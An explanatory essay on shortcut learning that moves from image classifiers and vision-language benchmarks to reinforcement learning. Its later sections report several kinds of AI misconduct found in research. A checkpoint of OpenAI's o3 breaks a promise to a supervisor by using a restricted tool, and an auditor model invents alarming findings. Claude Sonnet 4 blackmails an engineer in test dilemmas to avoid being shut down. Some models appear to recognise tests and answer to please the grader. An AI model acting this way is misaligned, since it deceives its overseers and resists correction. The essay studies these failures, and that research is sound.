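The function β is the line fitted to ordinary models. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a later test set whose makers repeated ImageNet's collection procedure. The original CLIP models lose about 6. Suppose a CLIP model scores 75% on ImageNet. The line predicts 63% on ImageNetV2, but the model gets 69%, so its effective robustness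 is 6 points. An ImageNet model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 68% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of zero, even though it does nearly as well as the CLIP model on ImageNetV2.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. Its training set was larger (400 million images) and more varied, with captions instead of class labels. It also used a loss that matches images with captions, and text prompts at test time. Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on this text and another on the class labels of the same pictures. The network trained on text was no more robust than the one trained on labels. In a second experiment, they used 15 million captioned Flickr pictures and replaced the language model with a search for class names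 in the captions. This worked about as well as CLIP's method.

Earlier experiments had ruled out training set size as the cause of CLIP's robustness advantage, since discarding random parts of a training set lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training images explains most of the advantage. Captions help indirectly, by making it possible to train on such a varied collection without labeling it by hand.

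In the cow and camel example, adding more varied photographs can remove the background rule's advantage. With another million photographs from P, the background rule would still be right 95% of the time and the shape rule 90%. Suppose the developer instead adds photographs from a second source, where the background rule is right only 60% of the time and the shape rule is still right 90% of the time. Once more than a seventh of all the photographs come from that source, the shape rule has the lower error on the whole collection. If the second source also shows 95% of its cows on grass and camels on sand, the background rule still has the lower error.

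### Animals in unusual places

A weakness of the test sets behind CLIP's good results is that researchers designed them around the failures of ImageNet models. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test around CLIP's failures instead.

The CounterAnimal dataset uses photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife. Its creators removed unclear pictures, labelled the background of each remaining one by hand, and ran a small CLIP model on them. For each kind of animal, they put photographs with the background where the model was most accurate in an easy group, and those with the background where it was least accurate in a hard group. They kept the 45 kinds for which accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between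 the groups. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

They then tested other models with all 1,000 ImageNet labels as options. In the table, ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-bigG are vision transformers of increasing size, and LAION is a collection of captioned images from the web.

| Model | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop (points) |
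|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Filtered web data, 2 billion | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

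Five times as much data from the same kind of source reduced the drop by less than one point. Stricter filtering of the data reduced it by almost six points, and a much larger model nearly halved it. ImageNet models had a smaller drop than CLIP models of the same size, the opposite of the earlier results.

That last comparison is weak evidence that CLIP relies more on backgrounds, because a CLIP model's mistakes determined which photographs counted as hard. Each family of models looks better on tests built from the other's errors. The drops among CLIP models are more informative, though the background may not explain all of them. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applied a method that separates the object from its background, the gap between the groups stayed at around 10% for one strong CLIP model and around 6% for another. The objects themselves may be harder to recognise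 in some photographs, as when a vulture in a tree has its wings folded.

### Traces of the camera

Unlike a snowy background, the traces that cameras and image-processing software leave in pixels are invisible to people. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied these traces in *Invisible Shortcuts*. The traces tend to vary with the subject of the photograph. In LAION, for example, photographs of football have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time.

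Cramér's V measures the strength of these links, from 0 for two unrelated properties to 1 when one determines the other. Its value for the class label and JPEG compression settings was 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces, so the broader dataset was worse in this case. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups of networks were also trained slightly differently.

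A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied the share of its images that used that setting. As the link between class and compression got stronger, a ResNet-50 trained on the images encoded more information about compression. It became less accurate on ordinary test images but more accurate on test images compressed according to the same scheme. It also encoded more information about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated.

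They repeated the test with captions, using three sets of 6.4 million LAION images in which the association between camera settings and subject, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396. The model trained on the set with the strongest association was the most easily misled by the camera and the worst at recognising content.

To measure how far such traces mislead a network, the researchers classified each test image by the training images that the network treated as most similar. The test image shared its compression setting with images of the right class in one condition and with images of the wrong classes in the other. The distraction is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions. They measured distraction from resizing in the same way and used a related test for phones and digital cameras. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, with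 two remedies.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Distraction, compression | Distraction, resizing | Distraction, camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 2.7 points | 4.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Random blur, grey and colour changes in training | 77.3% | 1.4 points | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Extra layer trained to hide compression | 77.2% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 points | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |

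The distraction is small in ordinary data, and either remedy removes much of it but lowers accuracy by about one point. The augmented network also did better on shifted images, with accuracy rising from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches of ImageNet objects. However, a sensitive network is better at telling AI-generated images from real ones.

### Familiar objects with a change

Vision-language models generate text answers to questions about images. Developers usually build them on a language model already trained on a very large amount of text, and such a model can correctly answer how many legs a chicken has without an image.

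Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested models on pictures that contradict this knowledge. They edited pictures of 23 birds and 68 mammals to add a leg, and asked "How many legs does this animal have?" They also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar subjects. Five leading models of early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy was 2.12% on the altered animals and 17.05% across all seven kinds of altered picture. About three quarters of their answers to the altered pictures would have been right for the usual version.

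A model could score perfectly on unaltered pictures by answering from memory, even if it can't count legs, so some of the failures may come from poor counting. But removing the background more than doubled accuracy, to 38.14%, and cut the share of familiar answers from 75.7% to 35.1%. A simple classifier could also read the number of legs from the output of the models' image-processing parts with 95.26% accuracy, so the models had this information but mostly did not use it.

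Larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, tended to do worse on this test than smaller ones. Two models trained specifically to count, one of them with 2 billion parameters, averaged 36.02%. GPT-5 and Grok-4 made similar mistakes in 2025. Several generations of newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results show that the shortcut can survive very broad training but don't measure how often current models use it.

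### Medical questions without the image

A related test removes the images. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tried this on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and the medical journal *JAMA*, each of which combines a short case description with one or more images. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer from the text alone. *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced the images in its own benchmark with blank ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, ran a set of open models on six medical benchmarks, and their figures below are averages over 13 configurations.

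| Date | Model | Questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | *JAMA* | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 175 that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | *OpenMedReason* | 72.0% | 54.9% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5 mini | *OpenMedReason* | 67.7% | 50.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | *OpenMedReason* | 57.3% | 43.3% |
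| September 2026 | Open models | Six benchmarks | 62.6% | 54.0% |

A model can score well without the image for a legitimate reason, since doctors also use the case description, and a good one can settle the diagnosis. The 175 questions give stronger evidence of a shortcut, because GPT-5 scored 37.7% on them without the image, while random guessing would score 20%. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, while its score with the image rose to 90.9%. It had apparently been using the particular combination of options, perhaps because these published questions were in its training data.

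The open models could also use the wording of the options. Given the options without the image or question, they scored 29.7%. In 306 questions, the right answer stood out because it was longer or more specific, and editing the options to remove this cue lowered accuracy by 6.6 points.

None of this shows that a model ignores an image when it has one. Gu and colleagues tested that by swapping the images in 40 questions so that a wrong option became right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpreted the drop as a sign of brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers, which were now wrong, so GPT-5 must have used the new image in many cases. Some of the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

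*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) found that models often don't report that an image is missing. When asked about pictures they hadn't been given, leading models confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. On six benchmarks, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. However, counts elsewhere in the paper imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half on three of these benchmarks. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading model they compared it with, and outscored radiologists by more than ten percent.

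They then deleted every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without its image. On the remaining quarter of a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the filter accounts for part of the drop. If GPT-5.1 gave the same answers with and without images, it would score zero on these questions.

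Benchmarks also differ in how much a model can answer from the text alone. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model answered 55.3% of yes-or-no questions correctly, only slightly more than the 52.0% it would have scored by always answering "no". A newer comparison, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026), tested models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 4,751 questions. Its results are hard to interpret because GPT-5.5 returned nothing in 79% of cases without the image and in 38% of cases with it. So the blank responses may not reflect proper caution, and they left only 805 questions for measuring how much the image helped GPT-5.5.

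### Which shortcuts can broader data weaken?

Broader data weakens a shortcut when the added sources break the correlation behind it. Miller and colleagues saw signs of this with networks pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining changed the relation between accuracy at familiar and new locations for camera-trap pictures, but not for satellite images. They suggest this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with a new camera trap but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

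Collecting more data does not remove a correlation that holds in nearly all of the available data. The web contains very few images of three-legged chickens, for example, so a model can assume that a chicken has two legs without counting them. Such shortcuts do little harm on ordinary photographs, but they would matter to someone using a model to look for exceptions, such as a misprinted flag. Models also remain weak at using shape, and none of the more than 200 networks in the silhouette comparison matched people, even though their training varied widely.

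New kinds of data also introduce new shortcuts. Larger image collections contain patterns created by the habits of more photographers and by more software, and published exam questions come with answers that a model can memorize. Learning from captions makes a model sensitive to words. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists spurious correlations better than linear classifiers, but is much more easily confused by text inside an image or by an ambiguous label like "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

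The effect of model size depends on the shortcut and the training method. Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal, but larger networks did worse on blond men in CelebA when training upweighted the rare groups. CLIP's training method does not reliably prevent shortcuts. Wang and colleagues, who built CounterAnimal, fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each kind of object usually had a particular background colour. The fine-tuned model did no better on new colours than a network trained in the ordinary way, even when the captions named the colour.

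Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit of broad training. Fang and colleagues cite experiments in which effective robustness fell almost steadily as developers fine-tuned a model for a particular task. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet networks applied directly to CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy on its newer version than the usual line predicts. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, such networks were more accurate, but their loss on the newer version matched the line's prediction.

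## What shortcuts do language models and agents learn?

The first language models that researchers found using shortcuts were also fine-tuned for a single task, natural language inference. In this task, as in MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and it can use negation words as a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected three other shortcuts. With each, the model answers "yes, it follows" when the words of the two sentences match in a certain way. The table gives an invented counterexample to each.

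| Rule | Answers "yes" if the second sentence | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the first | The nurse thanked the pilot. | The pilot thanked the nurse. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the first | The nurse beside the pilot laughed. | The pilot laughed. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the nurse laughed, the pilot slept. | The nurse laughed. |

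These rules work on most sentences that people write. For example, "The nurse quickly thanked the pilot" implies that the nurse thanked the pilot. Counterexamples are rare enough that a model can score well on ordinary test pairs without handling them.

McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a test set with many pairs on which the rules fail. Models trained on MultiNLI did very poorly on it, even BERT, which was then one of the best language models. A model that merely found these pairs hard would guess, and be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question, while a model that followed the rules would get nearly all of them wrong. So very low scores on these pairs suggest a shortcut rather than mere difficulty. These scores can't be used to predict the performance of today's models, which are far larger and learn from far more text.

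More recent models learn subtler shortcuts. Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that language models associate grammatical structures with subject areas and can answer based on the structure instead of the meaning. For example, if nearly all the training questions with a certain structure are about geography, a model could answer any question with that structure by naming a country, even if some of the words are nonsense. It could also do worse on a geography question whose structure it associates with law.

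### When the shortcut earns reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns from scores rather than correct answers. It acts in an environment (a task or simulated world), a program or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. A shortcut is a policy that earns high reward in the training environments but does not do what the developers intended elsewhere.

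The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then moved it to random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

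The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. The shortcut agent still dodges enemies competently while pursuing the wrong goal.

Varying the training data fixed the problem, as it does for image classifiers. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent can find coins anywhere. Running to the end now sometimes misses the coin, so it no longer earns the same reward as seeking the coin. It is encouraging that so little variety was enough, though CoinRun has only one obvious shortcut.

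In CoinRun the reward was correct in every training level, but two different policies both earned it, so the levels could not be used to tell them apart. In other cases the reward itself favours the shortcut, just as classifying by background was the best rule for cows and camels under P.

Reward models that favour long answers are a familiar example of shortcut learning. A reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use it to score a language model's answers during RL. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 65% of comparisons, because longer answers tend to cover more. Length then helps to predict their choice, and it is much easier to compute than accuracy. A reward model that relies on length may do well on held-out comparisons, but the language model can raise its score by padding its answers. When it does, the link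 between length and coverage disappears.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. One reward measured how concerning the findings were, and another was a yes-or-no score on models in which the researchers had planted a hidden behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

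If every model under investigation has a hidden problem, an auditor is never penalized for always raising the alarm. Rosu and Wang found that they had to mix in harmless models to keep false alarms low, which amounts to adding the missing minority group. They also replaced the scores with a judge that compares two investigations of the same model. When harmless models made up half of each batch, the auditor stayed above 99% on their measure of avoiding false alarms, and its audit quality rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6.

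### Reward as the feature

These shortcuts are all specific to particular tasks. A language model has learned a great deal about how developers train language models, so it could also learn a more general shortcut: work out what the grader will reward, and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and compares it to the shortcuts learned by the CoinRun agent and by the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals.

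People often confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each combination of the two. The boat in the table is a game-playing agent that went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

| | Unintended actions | Intended actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about reward | Writes code that fakes a passing test because that should score well | Decides against faking the test because a grader would probably notice |
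| Does not reason about reward | Steers a boat in circles to collect points | Solves the coding task |

The top right cell is the hard one to detect, since the model does what its developers want for a reason they would not want. Asking it directly would not help much, and neither would stating a grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise the test and respond to what it thinks the tester is looking for. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed:

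1. They generated documents, such as academic papers and news articles, according to which the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. A matching set of documents swapped the two preferences.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used list comprehensions.

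Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the measure as a difference between the two copies:

grader gap = (rate of list comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't)

If the documents only made list comprehensions more likely overall, both rates would rise by similar amounts and the difference would stay near zero. If the model gave more weight to users, the difference would be negative.

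The researchers applied this to checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints are not the public o3. Across 14 coding evaluations and three choices of style, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another. This makes it less likely that the gap in favour of the grader grew just because later checkpoints were better at absorbing documents.

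They then tested a higher-stakes choice, in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

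| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A developer who tested both checkpoints only when the model believed the grader rewards honesty would conclude that RL had made the model more honest, since the rate of broken promises fell from 24% to 9%. In the other column, the rate rose after RL.

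Training a model to reward-hack also widened the gap. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model, the gap on the list-comprehension test rose from 33 to 86 points. It changed far less for Kimi K2.5, which had learned reward hacking less strongly.

The trend may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. One person's course project on one model is weak evidence against the o3 result, but it suggests that RL does not always produce reward-seeking. It also leaves open which features of OpenAI's training mattered.

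### Why more variety may not help

The usual advice for shortcuts is to diversify the training data, as spreading out the coins did in CoinRun, but more variety could make reward-seeking worse. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

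The reasoning is easiest to follow with an equation from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which borrows from population genetics. In a common RL method, GRPO, the model attempts a task several times, and training reinforces each attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the average. Let π be the share of attempts that show some behaviour, and *g* the difference in average reward between attempts with it and attempts without it. Then:

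change in the behaviour's log-odds per batch ≈ 2κη × *g* × π(1 − π)

The constant κη depends on the training recipe. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 for a behaviour that occurs in half of all attempts but only about 0.001 for one that occurs in one attempt in a thousand, so rare behaviours spread slowly at first even if they earn more reward. The Beam developers fitted the constant to a single run and used it to predict the effects of RL in other runs. They found that a behaviour's starting frequency and advantage together predicted its later frequency better than starting frequency alone.

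Suppose each environment has its own trick, which the model uses in 1% of its attempts there. A general strategy, working out what the grader rewards, appears in 0.1% of attempts everywhere. Both have the same advantage, and 2κη*g* is 0.1. Each batch comes from one environment, so a trick becomes more common only on batches from its own environment, while the general strategy becomes more common on every batch. The table, calculated from the equation, shows the total number of batches each needs to reach half of all attempts, ignoring competition between them.

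| Number of environments | Separate tricks | General strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,080 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 10,800 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 108,000 | 10,100 |

The trick spreads first when there is one environment, but the general strategy spreads first when there are a hundred. If the general strategy started out ten times rarer, it would need roughly ten times as many environments to spread first. *Physics of RL* reports a similar trade-off, with a boundary that is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

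The calculation assumes that what the model learns about pleasing the grader in one environment carries over completely to the others. If it doesn't, the general strategy loses its advantage. The same arithmetic applies to any strategy that works in every environment, including doing what the user asked. Training on varied environments therefore favours general strategies over local tricks, but it does not by itself favour bad general strategies over good ones.

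Reward-seeking differs from other shortcuts because no training environment can penalise a competent reward-seeker. To do so, the environment would have to give a lower reward for the behaviour that earns a higher one. By contrast, an agent that always runs to the end of a level loses reward when the coin is in the middle. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the grader scores as well as a model that wants what its developers want, so adding environments may not separate the two. Looking for what stays the same across environments would not help either, because "do what the grader rewards" is about as stable as a rule can be.

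*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses RL on tasks with checkable answers and finds that a correct but specialised method can become less likely during training, while an easy general one, such as brute computation, takes over. GRPO measures each attempt against the average, so if a specialised method is right 60% of the time and the average attempt is right 70% of the time, training discourages the specialised method, even though it might have become the better one with practice.

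### Training on cases like the test

Developers who find bad behaviour in a test can train the model on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and averaged its rate of misconduct over three tests. The tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, would serve its goal.

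| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid misconduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also discuss ethics and values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user has the dilemma and asks for advice | 3 million | About 1% |

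Training on cases like the test reduced misconduct in the test, provided the answers gave reasons, but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

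The advice conversations looked much less like the test, because the model only talked to a user and took no actions of its own. Training on them matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data and gave the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an older version of the audit. The effects of training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about AIs behaving well also generalised to new situations. Together, these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

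The advice data differed in more than its distance from the test, because Claude had also reviewed each answer and rewritten it to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%. So the quality of the answers mattered a great deal, and a developer could not expect just any unrelated dataset to do as well.

These results also support using varied training data. Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When the researchers added tool descriptions to those chats and varied the accompanying instructions, misconduct fell substantially, even though the tools didn't help with the users' requests. Kutasov and colleagues think the earlier training didn't cover some situations, and that in those situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about rogue AIs.

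That explanation resembles underspecification, which Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents, so the fine-tuning examples alone did not determine what the models learned.

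None of this rules out reward-seeking, because a model that had become better at guessing what Anthropic's graders reward could also have improved on both the test and the audits. To test for reward-seeking, someone would have to change the models' beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

### Where agents differ from classifiers

Language models and agents resemble image classifiers in several respects. More than one rule does well in training, testing on new examples of the same kind can't distinguish these rules, and training tends to strengthen whichever is easier to learn. The CoinRun agent fits this description almost exactly.

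It fits agents less well because their own actions determine what data they see. A classifier trained on Waterbirds sees the same 240 counterexamples whatever it has learned so far, and a developer can give them more weight. If an agent would use the intended strategy in one attempt out of 1,000, a batch of 64 attempts has only about a 6% chance of including it, and training can't reinforce a strategy the agent never tries. A policy can also destroy a correlation by exploiting it, as with the padded answers. In both cases the data are no longer i.i.d., so Vapnik's bounds do not apply.

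A larger difference is that a capable model may represent what its developers intended. The cow classifier could not represent that people wanted it to look at the animal, but researchers can reasonably hope that it would do so if the data separated the animal from the shortcut. In one test by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, while a stray block of text in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even ones. The model weighed the request against the suggested reward in its written reasoning and answered 4. More examples of odd numbers would not have helped, because the model had already interpreted the request correctly.

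Methods for detecting shortcuts are also less reliable when a model can identify the intended rule. DeGrave and colleagues could swap the markers on two X-rays and trust the result because the network could not detect that it was being tested. When researchers wrote a prompt in which a grader's wishes conflicted with a user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. That is the intended answer, but a reward-seeking model would also give it if it predicted that its testers reward loyalty to users.
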